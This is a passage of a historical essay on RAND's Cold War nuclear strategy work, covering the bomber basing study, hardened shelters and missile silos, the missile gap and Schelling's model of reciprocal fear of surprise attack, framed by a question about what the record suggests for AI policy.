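# RAND's Cold War Analysts as Carriers of Nuclear Stability and Arms Control Ideas, and What Their Record Suggests for AI

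## RAND, the Air Force and the terms of nuclear strategy

The RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organization in Santa Monica, California, began just after the Second World War as a project of the US Army Air Forces, which became the Air Force in 1947. During the 1950s and 1960s its analysts, working mainly under Air Force contract, developed much of the vocabulary governments still use to discuss nuclear war. Some argued for protecting American forces and for agreements with the Soviet Union, while others, and sometimes the same people, argued for better ways to destroy Soviet weapons. RAND now also studies artificial intelligence, according to its *Our History*. Its nuclear record bears on whether analysts paid by one side of a rivalry are likely, when they work on AI, to propose that both sides hold back or that their own side pull ahead.

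### The contract and its limits

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces during World War II, wanted to keep the civilian scientists who had helped him fight it. In October 1945 he met with a researcher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the president of Douglas Aircraft and two Douglas engineers to plan what became Project RAND (Hounshell, *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, 1997). INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates the contract with Douglas to December 1945, and by March 1946 the project was running as a separate division of the company.

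The arrangement lasted two years. Douglas's managers came to think that housing the Air Force's privileged adviser was a conflict of interest that would hurt their chances of selling the Air Force aircraft, and RAND's researchers disliked working inside a company with products to sell. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* puts at $1 million in operating capital.

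The Air Force contract was broad. In a talk of about 1955, a RAND speaker said that the office of General Curtis LeMay, later the commander of America's nuclear bombers, had written the statement of work in 1946. It called on RAND to recommend "preferred methods, techniques, and instrumentalities" for air warfare. RAND and the Air Force read "preferred" as an economist would, to mean whatever does a given job most cheaply or does the most for a given budget. The same rules promised "independent objective analyses" and mentioned alternative strategies, which gave analysts a good deal of freedom. Still, the stated customer was one military service, and the stated aim was to help it fight.

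RAND's characteristic method was systems analysis, which compares courses of action by their expected costs, benefits and risks. A team from several disciplines would treat bombers, bases, tankers and enemy defenses as parts of one problem and count the total cost.

The best evidence that RAND was independent comes from 1962, when Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on consultants and Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert tried to rein RAND in. Frank Collbohm, RAND's president, replied that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it down. Zuckert's deputy gave way, complaining of a gun at his head. By then, as Hounshell notes, the Air Force depended heavily on RAND, and a newer contractor could hardly have replied as Collbohm did.

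RAND's most obvious constraint was its dependence on Air Force money. Frank Stanton, who chaired RAND's board in the 1960s, recalled in an oral history at Columbia University Libraries (2006) that the Air Force had paid for almost everything for many years, and that RAND generally discussed proposed studies with it. He did not recall the Air Force ever forbidding one, but he wanted a year's running costs in the bank in case a study offended the military or Congress and the funding stopped. This dependence could have affected what people at RAND proposed, even without a veto.

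RAND's independence also had less visible limits. A group of senior Air Force officers met RAND twice a year to discuss its program, and when the Air Staff drew up a list of long-range problems for RAND to study, RAND had already started or scheduled most of them. The speaker of about 1955 presented this as good news, but it may also mean that RAND's analysts had learned to share the Air Force's worries. The Air Force also had some control over the release of RAND's work. *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a volume of anniversary essays by RAND staff, mentions a late-1950s study of limited nuclear war that went against prevailing opinion and whose distribution the Air Staff delayed. In the same volume, Carl Builder, a longtime analyst, adds that people with radical ideas often had to get past skeptical colleagues and a nervous RAND management before they could argue with the Air Force.

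### The plans the analysts were reacting to

Right after 1945, the United States had only a few atomic bombs, each weighing more than 5,000 pounds, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine there was little deep thinking about how to use them. In the 1950s Washington adopted "massive retaliation", a threat to answer Soviet nuclear aggression with a full nuclear counterattack. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range bomber force, was responsible for carrying out that counterattack. LeMay ran SAC from Omaha, Nebraska.

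In March 1954 SAC briefed about 30 officers from all the services, and a naval officer's notes survive as the U.S. Navy's *SAC Briefing 18 MAR 1954* (1954). SAC then had 835 bombers, and 31 operational and staging bases in the United States and overseas. Under its preferred plan, SAC would first move tankers and bombers to the overseas bases. Then 735 bombers would approach the Soviet Union from many directions, cross its radar screen at the same moment and drop 600 to 750 bombs within about two hours. The officer came away with the impression that virtually all of Russia would be a "smoking, radiating ruin". SAC's target planning covered up to 1,700 aiming points, including 409 airfields, and "blunting" the Soviet ability to attack had top priority.

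A plan like this works far better for the side that moves first. The early jet bombers had short ranges, so SAC based many of them close to the Soviet Union, where Soviet bombers could reach them with little or no warning. Builder writes that Air Force planners assumed they would somehow learn of an attack in time to launch before the Soviets did. Official policy was that the United States would never strike first. When an officer at the briefing asked LeMay how his plans fitted that policy, LeMay said that he was not advocating preventive war, but that a country pushed far enough into a corner would not hesitate to strike first. *Winning armageddon*, a history of his years at SAC, calls his position preemption, which differs from preventive war in that the attack comes only once the enemy is clearly preparing its own.

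SAC had a fair idea of what would happen if the Soviets struck first. The briefers showed estimates for a surprise attack with 25 to 75 weapons aimed at SAC. The estimates were percentages that make sense only as the share of the force SAC would lose. On middling assumptions, the loss was 69 percent with no warning, 23 percent with two hours' warning, 10 percent with six hours and 3.4 percent with 36 hours. On the assumptions most favorable to the Soviets, it was 90 percent with no warning. The note-taker believed that the figures rested on RAND studies. LeMay was already running surprise drills, some of them late on Saturday afternoons, to see how quickly his planes could get off the ground. RAND's bomber basing study would instead argue for assuming that the enemy strikes first and building a force that survives the attack.

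### What the terms mean

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each keep 100 bombers in the open on a few airfields, and each attacking bomber destroys two of the other side's bombers on the ground. Suppose also that 20 bombers reaching either side's cities would be enough to devastate that side.

If A attacks first with 50 bombers, B loses all 100 and A still has 50 left. A has a *first-strike capability*, the ability to attack first and destroy so much of the enemy's force that its reply is tolerable. B has no *second-strike capability*, which is the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate with devastating force. But B could have done the same to A by attacking first, and both know it, so in a crisis each has a reason to strike first even if neither wants a war. *Crisis stability* is the condition in which neither side gains enough by striking first to be tempted.

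If both sides put their bombers in shelters strong enough that it takes two attackers to destroy one, A can send all 100 of its bombers and destroy only 50 of B's. B can then send its other 50 against A's cities, after A has used its whole force. Both sides now have a second-strike capability, so neither needs to strike first.

A's attack on the airfields is *counterforce*, meaning that it targets the enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons, rather than its cities. SAC's 409 airfields were counterforce targets. *Damage limitation* is the broader aim of reducing the harm one would suffer in a nuclear war, whether by striking enemy weapons, by active defense (shooting down incoming bombers or missiles) or by sheltering the population. Suppose A builds air defenses that shoot down 40 of B's 50 surviving bombers. Ten get through, half of what B needs. A's citizens are safer, but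 B has lost its second-strike capability. A may now be tempted to attack, and if B suspects this, it has reason to worry about waiting. Much of the Cold War argument over nuclear forces was about this problem.

*Arms-race stability* is a condition in which neither side has a strong reason to answer the other's forces by building more. In the earlier example with shelters but no air defenses, if A buys 50 extra bombers, its 150 attackers can destroy 75 of B's. That leaves B with 25, which is still enough, so B doesn't need to respond. Once A has air defenses, B does need to build, because it requires ten more bombers just to get 20 through against A's original 100. In the mid-1960s the Pentagon made B's requirement a standard for its own forces. Under this standard, called *assured destruction*, the United States must be able to destroy a set share of Soviet society after absorbing an attack.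 The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) includes a memorandum on Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara's role in the concept's origin.

The real disputes were mostly about numbers that the example assumes, such as how accurate an attack would be, how much warning there would be, and how many surviving weapons would be enough.

*Arms control* also differs from disarmament, which means cutting or abolishing weapons. Arms control is cooperation between rivals over weapons to make war less likely or less destructive, and it need not reduce their number. Robert Levine, an economist who joined RAND in 1957, writes in RAND's anniversary volume that people seldom if ever used the phrase before the mid-1950s, and that arms control could in some circumstances call for *more* weapons. The example of A and B shows why. If they cut their forces from 100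 bombers to 10 but leave them in the open, five attackers can still destroy ten, so the temptation to strike first is unchanged, although a war would do less damage, which is a fair point in favor of disarmament. If they instead keep 100 sheltered bombers each and agree to do without air defenses, they are practicing arms control without disarming.

### Restraint, advantage and something between

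Many of RAND's proposals were neither clearly peaceful nor clearly warlike. A *restraint idea* is a proposal that rivals each hold back something they could build or do, like the agreement to forgo air defenses. An *advantage idea* aims to improve one side's position relative to its rival, as A's air defenses do. A *unilateral stability measure* is a step one side takes alone that lowers both sides' incentive to strike first. If B shelters its bombers while A does nothing, A gains less by attacking, and B has less reason to attack in a hurry because it no longer fears losing all its bombers on the ground. Some danger remains because A's bombers are still exposed.

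Unilateral stability measures matter because a military sponsor can want them for its own reasons. The Air Force did not have to trust Moscow to want bombers that could survive an attack. An analyst on an Air Force contract could therefore make war less likely without asking either side to accept limits. RAND had many arms controllers if such work counts as restraint, but rather few if it counts as seeking advantage. Some measures are hard to classify. LeMay's quick take-offs would have saved bombers from a surprise attack, but only if commanders acted on warnings, which could be false.

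### How ideas reached officials

RAND reported some of its results in classified briefings. The speaker from about 1955 thought personal contact with decision makers was perhaps the quickest and most effective way to report results, and RAND also gave formal briefings at every level of the Air Force. An approved distribution list determined who else could see its reports. Audiences could be reluctant to listen. One RAND team, whose results cast doubt on NATO's "tripwire" strategy for defending Europe, waited a week in Paris before the Supreme Allied Commander agreed to let them present.

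Published work reached a wider audience. By about 1955 RAND was issuing roughly 100 unclassified papers a year and had published sixteen books, though these dealt mainly with Soviet affairs and mathematics. Its books on strategy came later. When McNamara took over the Pentagon in 1961, he could read Bernard Brodie's *Strategy in the Missile Age* or Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War*. James Digby, a RAND manager for many years, thinks the most influential book may in some ways have been Charles Hitch and Roland McKean's *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, which McNamara had studied carefully shortly before he became secretary.

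RAND people also served on advisory panels and delegations. In the late 1950s they contributed to the Gaither committee, which the National Security Council sponsored, and to a Geneva conference on preventing surprise attack, in which the Soviet Union took part.

Some RAND analysts took government jobs. William Kaufmann came to the Pentagon from RAND as a consultant in 1961 and then drafted speeches and policy memoranda for several defense secretaries (Li 2016). An analyst in that position worked for a civilian secretary who might well disagree with the Air Force, RAND's sponsor. Digby admits that the way the newcomers examined the services' proposals sometimes strained RAND's relations with the Air Force.

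### What would count as influence

Officials can hear an idea without changing their decisions because of it. American Heritage credits the atmosphere at RAND with gradually creating a doctrine of nuclear weapons, deterrence and war fighting, but such a broad claim is hard to check. Historians can more easily test whether one idea changed one decision by examining the timing, the documents and what would probably have happened without RAND.

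An idea cannot have caused a decision made before it, but coming first does little to prove influence. RAND's first report, in May 1946, showed that the United States could put a satellite into orbit, more than a decade before anyone did. Builder concedes that the study attracted little attention and, though it anticipated the Air Force's work in space, may not have shaped it.

Documents are better evidence, especially memoranda or drafts in which officials use an analyst's argument or figures while they are deciding. The 1954 briefing notes suggest that RAND's estimates had reached SAC, but they do not show that SAC changed a plan because of them.

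The hardest thing to establish is what officials would have done without RAND. In February 1954 RAND's Bruno Augenstein reported that hydrogen bombs, more powerful and more compact than expected, made intercontinental missiles worth building even if they were not very accurate. Shortly afterwards a government committee under the mathematician John von Neumann recommended much the same, and RAND's anniversary volume credits the two reports with prompting the Air Force's missile program. RAND had briefed the committee in 1953 and may have helped to persuade it, but the committee probably would have known about the new bombs anyway. Criticism of the war plans also came from outside RAND. In 1949 the Harmon Report found fault with one of the earliest plans, code-named TROJAN.

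Historians have written far more about the bomber basing study than about the rest of RAND's output, which can also give a misleading picture of RAND. Hounshell compares judging RAND by that study to describing an elephant from its tail.

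## The bomber basing study and the survivable force

In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff, asked RAND to help choose new overseas bases for SAC's bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, took on the work with two economists, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and with R. J. Lutz. Within two years they told the Air Force that most of its bombers should not fight from overseas bases, because Soviet bombs would destroy them on the ground there.

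### Where to put the bombers

There was a good case for bases near the Soviet Union. Most of the bombers SAC expected to have in 1956 were B-47s, which could attack targets up to 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling. The Soviet industrial heartland was at least 3,300 nautical miles from SAC's nearest American base. Bombers based closer could also fly more often. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) asked whether it mattered that a force based overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force flying from home. Builder writes in RAND's anniversary volume that the Air Force expected the study to identify the set of bases that would make its bombers most effective in a first strike.

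Vulnerability came into the work early, though at first only as a reason to avoid particular bases. RAND's *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952) replied to colleagues who wanted a list of SAC's planned overseas bases, and suggested that some of the vulnerable bases might be dropped from it. That year General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked RAND to speed up the study. The team finished it in 1953 and published the full report in April 1954.

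*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) evaluated bases by their distance from the targets, the best places to enter Soviet air defenses, the source of supplies, and the places from which the Soviets could attack them. A base near the targets is also near the entry points, but it is far from its supplies and closer to Soviet attack. SAC accepted those disadvantages in its plan for 1956. About 1,600 B-47s, including reconnaissance versions, would spend peacetime mostly on 30 American bases. Once war began, nearly all those ready for combat would fly to about 70 overseas bases and fight from there.

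The team compared four ways of operating. The bombers could fight from bases close to the Soviet Union, with better defenses than SAC had planned, or from bases somewhat farther back. They could also stay based in the United States and refuel either from tankers in the air or by landing briefly overseas.

Air refueling was expensive because each additional tanker added less range than the one before. A B-47 force that could reach targets 3,600 nautical miles away cost three times as much as one limited to 1,750 miles. At 4,200 miles it cost five times as much, and at 5,200 miles ten times. An overseas refueling base, by contrast, added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing, not counting the cost of defending the base. Destroying 80 percent of a chosen set of Soviet industrial targets cost 3.2 times as much with a force that refueled only in the air as with one that refueled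 on the ground.

The team then modeled a Soviet attack on SAC's bases. With too little warning of an attack with 120 atomic bombs, SAC would lose 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers on its American bases. With adequate warning, it could fly most of them away and lose less than 20 percent. There would seldom be time to do this overseas, because five-sixths of the planned bases there were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. A small number of bombs would destroy most of the bombers that had survived at home and moved to these bases.

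Refueling bases were safer because they were usually empty. A bomber landing near Soviet territory would stay only two or three hours. SAC could have more such bases than it needed, use them irregularly and park dummy bombers on the unoccupied ones, so that the Soviets would waste bombs. Against a light Soviet attack of 30 bombs, fighting from close-in bases cost more than refueling on the ground but less than refueling in the air. Against 120 bombs, it cost as much as refueling in the air. Bases farther back were the worst option because they needed expensive tankers and were about as exposed as the close ones.

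Wohlstetter and colleagues also found that even if bombers based overseas flew twice as often, a force based at home and refueled on the ground would destroy targets faster for the same money. The overseas force had to spend too much of its budget on defenses and on bombers that never took off.

The basing study's result depended on Soviet strength, and the study acknowledged that overseas bases would look better if the Soviet atomic force turned out much smaller than expected. It also measured every system by the targets it destroyed. On that measure, it offered the Air Force a cheaper way to bomb Soviet industry, and RAND could have made the same case to a commander with no interest in stability.

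### From surviving bombers to deterrence

The link between protecting bombers and preventing war is clearest in a shorter paper on Soviet missiles, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) supposed that the Soviets could destroy most of SAC before it took off. The American threat to retaliate would then be empty, and the United States could seriously harm the Soviet Union only by striking first. This would make both sides "trigger happy", like the two rivals who keep their bombers in the open. A SAC that could survive an attack would reduce the pressure on both sides to strike first.

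Deterrence depends on the part of the force that survives an attack, however large the force was beforehand. An unprotected force can even be worse than useless, because it is worth attacking and easy to destroy. Thomas Schelling later formally modeled the fear that exposed forces create on both sides, and RAND analysts have since applied the idea of survivability to AI.

RAND returned to the subject in *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), a staff report for the Air Force's director of plans. The report dealt mainly with bombers in the United States and with the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union were developing. RAND's analysts worked through many possible Soviet attacks on maps, taking into account routes, winds, radar coverage and the number of aircraft that would break down on the way. The table shows four of these attacks.

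| Attack assumed by RAND | Warning and readiness | Result for the American force |
|---|---|---|
| 148 bombers in 1956, flying fairly low and around the radars | About 30 minutes of warning on average | 95 percent of aircraft lost |
| 500 heavy bombers in 1961, flying fairly direct routes | More than four hours on average, no alert | 12 percent of aircraft take off ready for combat |
| 300 heavy bombers in 1961, flying around the distant radar line | Less than an hour at over half the bases, no alert | Just over 30 percent of bombers survive, and only a few percent take off ready for combat |
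| 250 missiles in 1961 | A 15-minute alert | About 70 percent of bombers and tankers damaged |

The second attack in the table shows why survival alone was not enough. Most of the aircraft escaped, but without full crews, fuel or working bombing systems, and a second wave could catch them at the airfields where they landed. RAND therefore proposed about fifty measures, including better radar to the south, moving units away from the coasts, spare airfields and shelters. The program would cost $3.4 billion over six years, about 5 percent of what the country already planned to spend on SAC and its defense. RAND calculated that over 80 percent of the bombers would survive an attack in 1961 if the Air Force carried out all the measures.

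The report also challenged two common responses to Soviet strength. The usual American reaction to a new Soviet bomber or missile was a crash program to build something similar. RAND called matching the Soviets plane for plane "irrelevant to the problem of deterrence" in the strict sense, because one Soviet aircraft over a base could destroy 65 on the ground. Others hoped that SAC could strike just before a Soviet attack, which was more or less LeMay's position. RAND answered that American leaders would need time and wide consultation to decide on this, and that the plan might leak. Intelligence would rarely settle the matter, because "Perhaps" was the most positive answer analysts could ever expect to give when asked whether the Soviets were about to attack.

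### Concrete against inaccuracy

The basing study had rejected shelters as a main defense for bombers in the 1950s because attacking bombers could drop large bombs accurately enough to destroy almost any shelter the team had examined. Early missiles, however, would miss by miles, and Wohlstetter and Hoffman saw that concrete shelters could therefore protect against them.

Their reasoning needs only one formula. Let R be the distance at which a bomb destroys its target, and C the missile's circular error probable, meaning the radius of the circle within which half the missiles land. The chance that one arriving missile destroys a single small target is

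P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

Wohlstetter and Hoffman assumed a half-megaton warhead and a C of three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet. For an unsheltered bomber, R is 17,400 feet, so P is a little under one half. An underground shelter that withstands a blast pressure of 55 pounds per square inch cuts R to about 3,600 feet. P then falls to less than 3 percent, because the formula squares the ratio of R to C. If only the bomb's crater could destroy the shelter, R would be about 600 feet and P less than a tenth of 1 percent, but nobody yet knew whether engineers could build such a shelter or what it would cost.

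By 1956 RAND was recommending shelters that could withstand pressures of 200 pounds per square inch. It estimated that 250 Soviet missiles could destroy 80 percent of an unprotected SAC, but that destroying the same share of a SAC in these shelters would take 16,800. Building more bases could not give SAC a similar advantage, because the Soviets could answer each new base with a few more bombs. A shelter for one B-52, with an elevator and a sliding steel roof, would cost about $1.6 million.

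RAND applied the same reasoning to American missiles, which many people assumed were naturally safe on the ground. The Air Force planned an initial force of 120 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). RAND calculated that 24 Soviet missiles could destroy 80 percent of them if they were grouped in three complexes without shelter. If the missiles had shelters built to withstand blast pressure of 200 pounds per square inch, the Soviets would need 7,600 missiles to do the same damage, even before allowing for those that failed to launch.

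This defense is weak against accurate missiles. If the half-megaton missile aimed at a 55-pound shelter had an error of half a nautical mile instead of three, its chance of destroying the bomber would rise from under 3 percent to about 62 percent. Wohlstetter and Hoffman understood that accuracy mattered. They reasoned that the Soviets might also harden their bases, so American forces could well include some accurate weapons with very large warheads for use against hard targets. Their paper on protecting SAC from a first strike therefore also gave the Air Force a reason to buy the weapons needed to carry one out.

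### The argument in public

The basing reports were classified, so most people outside government first heard the argument from an article. Wohlstetter wrote a long version for RAND in November 1958 and published a shorter one in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1959) challenged the comfortable belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs automatically deter each other, which he attributed to many people, including Winston Churchill and the diplomat George Kennan.

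One of Wohlstetter's examples came from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even a country with ten thousand missiles would be mad to attack one that had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He calculated that each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack by the whole Soviet force, even if the ten were dispersed and very strongly sheltered.

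Wohlstetter described six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defenses, and destroy its targets despite civil defense. Losses compound from one hurdle to the next. If 70 percent of the weapons that reached each of the last five hurdles got past it, only about 17 percent of the force would destroy its targets. Wohlstetter doubted that any weapon then in prospect would clear all six easily, including the solid-fueled missiles that their promoters thought had solved the problem.

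The main objection concerns Soviet intentions. Kennan thought the American worry about surprise attack was obsessive, and the British physicist Patrick Blackett argued that if strategic airpower really had abolished global war, the West should ask how little it needed to spend to keep it that way. A Soviet leader would have had to trust an enormous, unrehearsed operation to work almost perfectly, since a few surviving bombers could destroy Moscow. Wohlstetter replied that an attacker chooses the time and the plan, and so is less uncertain than the defender. RAND's 1956 report had also cited Pearl Harbor. In November 1941 American officers thought a Japanese attack improbable because the risks were too great, but Japanese planners decided to go ahead even though they mostly rated their chances at worse than even.

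Wohlstetter's calculations were strong evidence about what an attack could do to SAC, but rather weak evidence about whether anyone in Moscow would order one. Pearl Harbor shows that governments sometimes take such gambles, but the Japanese weren't risking a nuclear reply.

The article was also easy to use for other purposes. When *Air Force* magazine reprinted it in February 1959, the editor, John Loosbrock, told readers that a deterrent must be "overwhelming — not marginal". He used the article to argue against minimum deterrence, the theory that having the bombs to destroy Soviet cities was enough. Wohlstetter also rejected minimum deterrence, but he had argued that the size of a force before an attack proves little, so his article was a strange basis for a call for overwhelming numbers.

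### What the Air Force adopted

RAND's team briefed its findings throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. James Digby, who advised the team informally, writes in RAND's anniversary volume that the Air Force at first resisted the recommendations but heeded them around 1960, while developing the Atlas missile. Builder similarly recalls that the solution was unpopular with many officers and that pressing it so hard did not endear the researchers to their opponents.

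The best-known case study of the episode, Bruce Smith's *The RAND Corporation* (1966), describes an earlier success. Smith, a political scientist, writes that the Air Force Council, a board of senior generals, accepted the substance of the recommendations in the fall of 1953, after an Air Staff committee had examined them.

The accounts conflict less if the recommendations are considered separately. The record favors Smith on refueling. Wohlstetter and colleagues noted that since early 1954 the Air Force had been planning for some B-47 wings to fly from the United States and stop overseas for fuel. The change was partial, since SAC's preferred plan in March 1954 still began by moving bombers and tankers to bases abroad. Digby is right about shelters. In 1956 RAND was still asking the Air Force to design and test them, and the bombers never got the shelter program RAND proposed. SAC relied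 more on getting its bombers into the air quickly, and by 1960 it had about a third of them on 15-minute ground alert.

It is harder to say how much of this the Air Force would have done anyway. By the analysts' own account, the plans were changing because the Soviet nuclear stockpile was growing, SAC already intended its heavy bombers to operate from home, and the Air Force wanted to be able to fight across oceans. RAND probably made the change faster and more coherent. Builder comes close to claiming that RAND turned the Air Force from a first-strike to a second-strike posture. That claim is too strong, because the Air Force could move its bombers out of reach and still plan to attack first.

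The clearest physical result was the missile silo. The first Atlas launchers stood above ground, and Digby credits Rowen with making the case for putting later ones in protected underground silos. General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor at SAC, similarly told Congress that missile sites had to be hard because he could not see the United States launching missiles on radar warning alone. Wohlstetter (1960) quoted Power with approval in *On the Value of Overseas Bases*. Unlike a bomber, a missile launched on a false alarm cannot be called back, yet a country whose missiles might not survive an attack is under pressure to launch them on a warning that may be false. The Air Force later put its much larger Minuteman force in silos from the start.

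### The missile gap

The idea also reached the White House through the Gaither Committee, which President Eisenhower had set up in 1957 to study civil defense. Its chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, also chaired RAND's board. The committee reported that November, a month after the Soviets launched Sputnik. It gave first priority to protecting SAC through alert, dispersal and hardening, much as RAND had. It also proposed raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and spending about $25 billion on fallout shelters. Eisenhower did not accept the shelter program. Details of the secret report soon leaked to the newspapers and added to the alarm.

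RAND had assumed large Soviet missile forces in its own work. In 1954 Wohlstetter and Hoffman calculated that about 150 missiles could destroy over 80 percent of SAC's bombers, and thought the Soviets could have enough nuclear material for that many by 1960. Air Force intelligence later estimated that the Soviets would be producing ICBMs in series by 1960 or 1961, and RAND tested attacks by 250 and 500 ICBMs. RAND presented these as attacks the Soviets might be able to make, and said it generally assumed lower Soviet capabilities than intelligence estimates did. An official reading the results could still easily conclude that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor.

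The missile gap did not exist. In June 1961 the national intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. By September, with better satellite photographs, the estimate was 10 to 25. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst advising the Pentagon, recalls in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he heard at SAC headquarters in August that Power believed the Soviets had about a thousand missiles. He recalls learning the following month that the photographs showed four. Ellsberg had shared his colleagues' fear of a surprise attack, but he came to see the number as evidence that the Soviets had not been trying to get a first-strike capability.

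The discovery weakened the picture of a Soviet leadership racing to exploit the vulnerability of American bombers, but it didn't refute RAND's arithmetic. RAND's hypothetical attack for 1956 needed 148 bombers and no missiles, and parked aircraft were fragile whoever had more ICBMs. The discovery also meant that, by Wohlstetter and Hoffman's reasoning, the Soviet Union was the trigger-happy side in 1961, because its few exposed missiles faced a much larger American force. RAND had observed in 1956 that both sides could protect their forces, but its recommendations dealt only with the American force.

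### Protection, restraint and a larger force

The best ideas in the basing study and the 1956 report were unilateral stability measures, namely home basing, brief stops overseas and hardened missile sites. Neither document based its main recommendations on a bargain in which both rivals showed restraint. Wohlstetter and colleagues went a little further when they advised SAC to separate its plan for evacuating bombers from its plan for sending them to attack. Commanders could then save the force without starting a war, although the Soviets might not have known whether they were watching an evacuation or an attack.

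Other recommendations protected or enlarged the force without restraining anyone. RAND said in 1956 that it had nothing to contribute on how many B-52s the country needed, but it advised against cutting the force to pay for protection, because uncertainty about Soviet strength called for a large SAC. Wohlstetter and Hoffman's accurate weapons for hard targets were meant to give the United States an advantage. Damage limitation, which Wohlstetter defended in 1960, was also meant to do this, at least in part. He conceded that a force able to blunt a Soviet attack might look like preparation for an American first strike, and he thought it acceptable only alongside a very strong second-strike capability.

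Wohlstetter's reasoning led him to doubt the wisdom of putting unprotected Thor and Jupiter missiles in allied countries, where the Soviets could easily destroy them. He warned that such missiles could make the balance less stable. The United States put Thors in Britain and Jupiters in Italy and Turkey anyway.

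## Schelling's model of mutual fear and the new meaning of arms control

In the spring of 1958 Thomas Schelling, a Yale economist on sabbatical in London, wrote a paper about how two governments that both prefer peace could go to war because each fears the other will strike first. RAND issued it that year as P-1342, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. Schelling had spent the previous summer at RAND as a visiting consultant but had not worked with Wohlstetter's group. The Air Force probably did not ask for the paper, since RAND's P series carried work that authors usually did on their own time.

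War by mistake was already a public worry. SAC now had bombers on ground alert, and some of the alarms that launched them would be false. Benjamin Wilson recounts in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), a history of Schelling's paper, that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked that April whether the Soviets could tell a launch on a false alarm from a real attack. The same month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how two bomber fleets might sight each other over the Arctic and each conclude that war had begun. Most strategists had been asking how to deter an enemy who wanted to attack, but Schelling thought a war that neither side wanted was the harder problem.

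### The burglar downstairs

Schelling imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that Schelling is about to shoot, or that Schelling thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on without end. Business partners are in the same position if each is slightly tempted to run off with the firm's money and suspects that the other is too.

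Schelling wanted to know whether a small temptation on each side could grow through this chain of suspicion until one side attacked, even if both reasoned correctly. He first wrote the chain as a list of probabilities: the chance that the enemy wants to attack, the chance that he thinks we want to, the chance that he thinks we think he wants to. This failed because each probability was a new guess that didn't follow from the one before.

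He then built a simple game, which he later reprinted with the rest of the paper in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980). Each side either attacks or holds back. Peace is worth 1 to each of them, catching the other unprepared is worth 0.5, a simultaneous attack is worth 0, and being caught is worth −0.5. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking when it shouldn't, because its leaders are irrational, the other side has misread what they want, or somebody makes a mistake.

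If that chance is 0.2 for each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 0.8 for each, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack, although they would do better if both could bind themselves to wait. When both chances are below 0.5, neither side has reason to attack, and since both know this, neither has to fear that the other will attack out of fear. When either chance is above 0.5, the other side attacks in self-defense, and the first side foresees this and attacks too. The chain of suspicion adds nothing in either case. Schelling got the same answer when he let the two sides move in turn.

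### A threshold for striking first

The idea of a threshold is easier to follow in a simplified example, which is not Schelling's. Suppose a government loses L1 if it strikes first, L2 if the enemy strikes first, and nothing if peace lasts. It puts the chance of an enemy attack at p. Striking costs L1 for certain, and waiting costs L2 with probability p. The government strikes if

p × L2 > L1, or p > L1/L2

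Let L2 be 100. If the enemy keeps its bombers in the open, a first strike destroys most of them and L1 may be only 20. The threshold is then 0.2, so a government that sees one chance in four of an attack will strike. If the enemy's forces can survive and retaliate, L1 might be 90, which raises the threshold to 0.9, so a government would strike only if it were nearly certain of being attacked.

The example agrees with a general rule that Schelling gave in a footnote. He compared the loss from attacking needlessly, here 20, with the loss from failing to attack when the enemy is about to, here 100 − 20 = 80. Odds of 20 to 80 are the same as a probability of 0.2.

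The example leaves out most of what makes a crisis hard to manage. It takes p as given, although Schelling was trying to explain where p comes from. It includes no false alarms and no options between striking and waiting, such as dispersing the bombers or telephoning Moscow. It also treats a government as one person who cares only about average losses.

The model's result also depends on setting the cost of peace at zero. The political scientist Robert Jervis argues in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that early writers on arms control neglected what states expected from a world that stayed at peace. Suppose a government expects peace to cost it 30, perhaps because it is about to lose an ally. With L1 at 20, it now strikes however unlikely an enemy attack is. With L1 at 90, it still waits unless p is above about 0.86. Protected forces still help, but the government's reason for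 war is no longer fear of attack.

### Warnings that can be wrong

Schelling got the spiral he was looking for only when he assumed that each side acted from nervousness rather than calculation. When a homeowner confronts a burglar, each makes the other more nervous, and the chance of a shot rises each time. But governments are supposed to calculate, so Schelling wanted a model in which calculating sides would also fall into the spiral.

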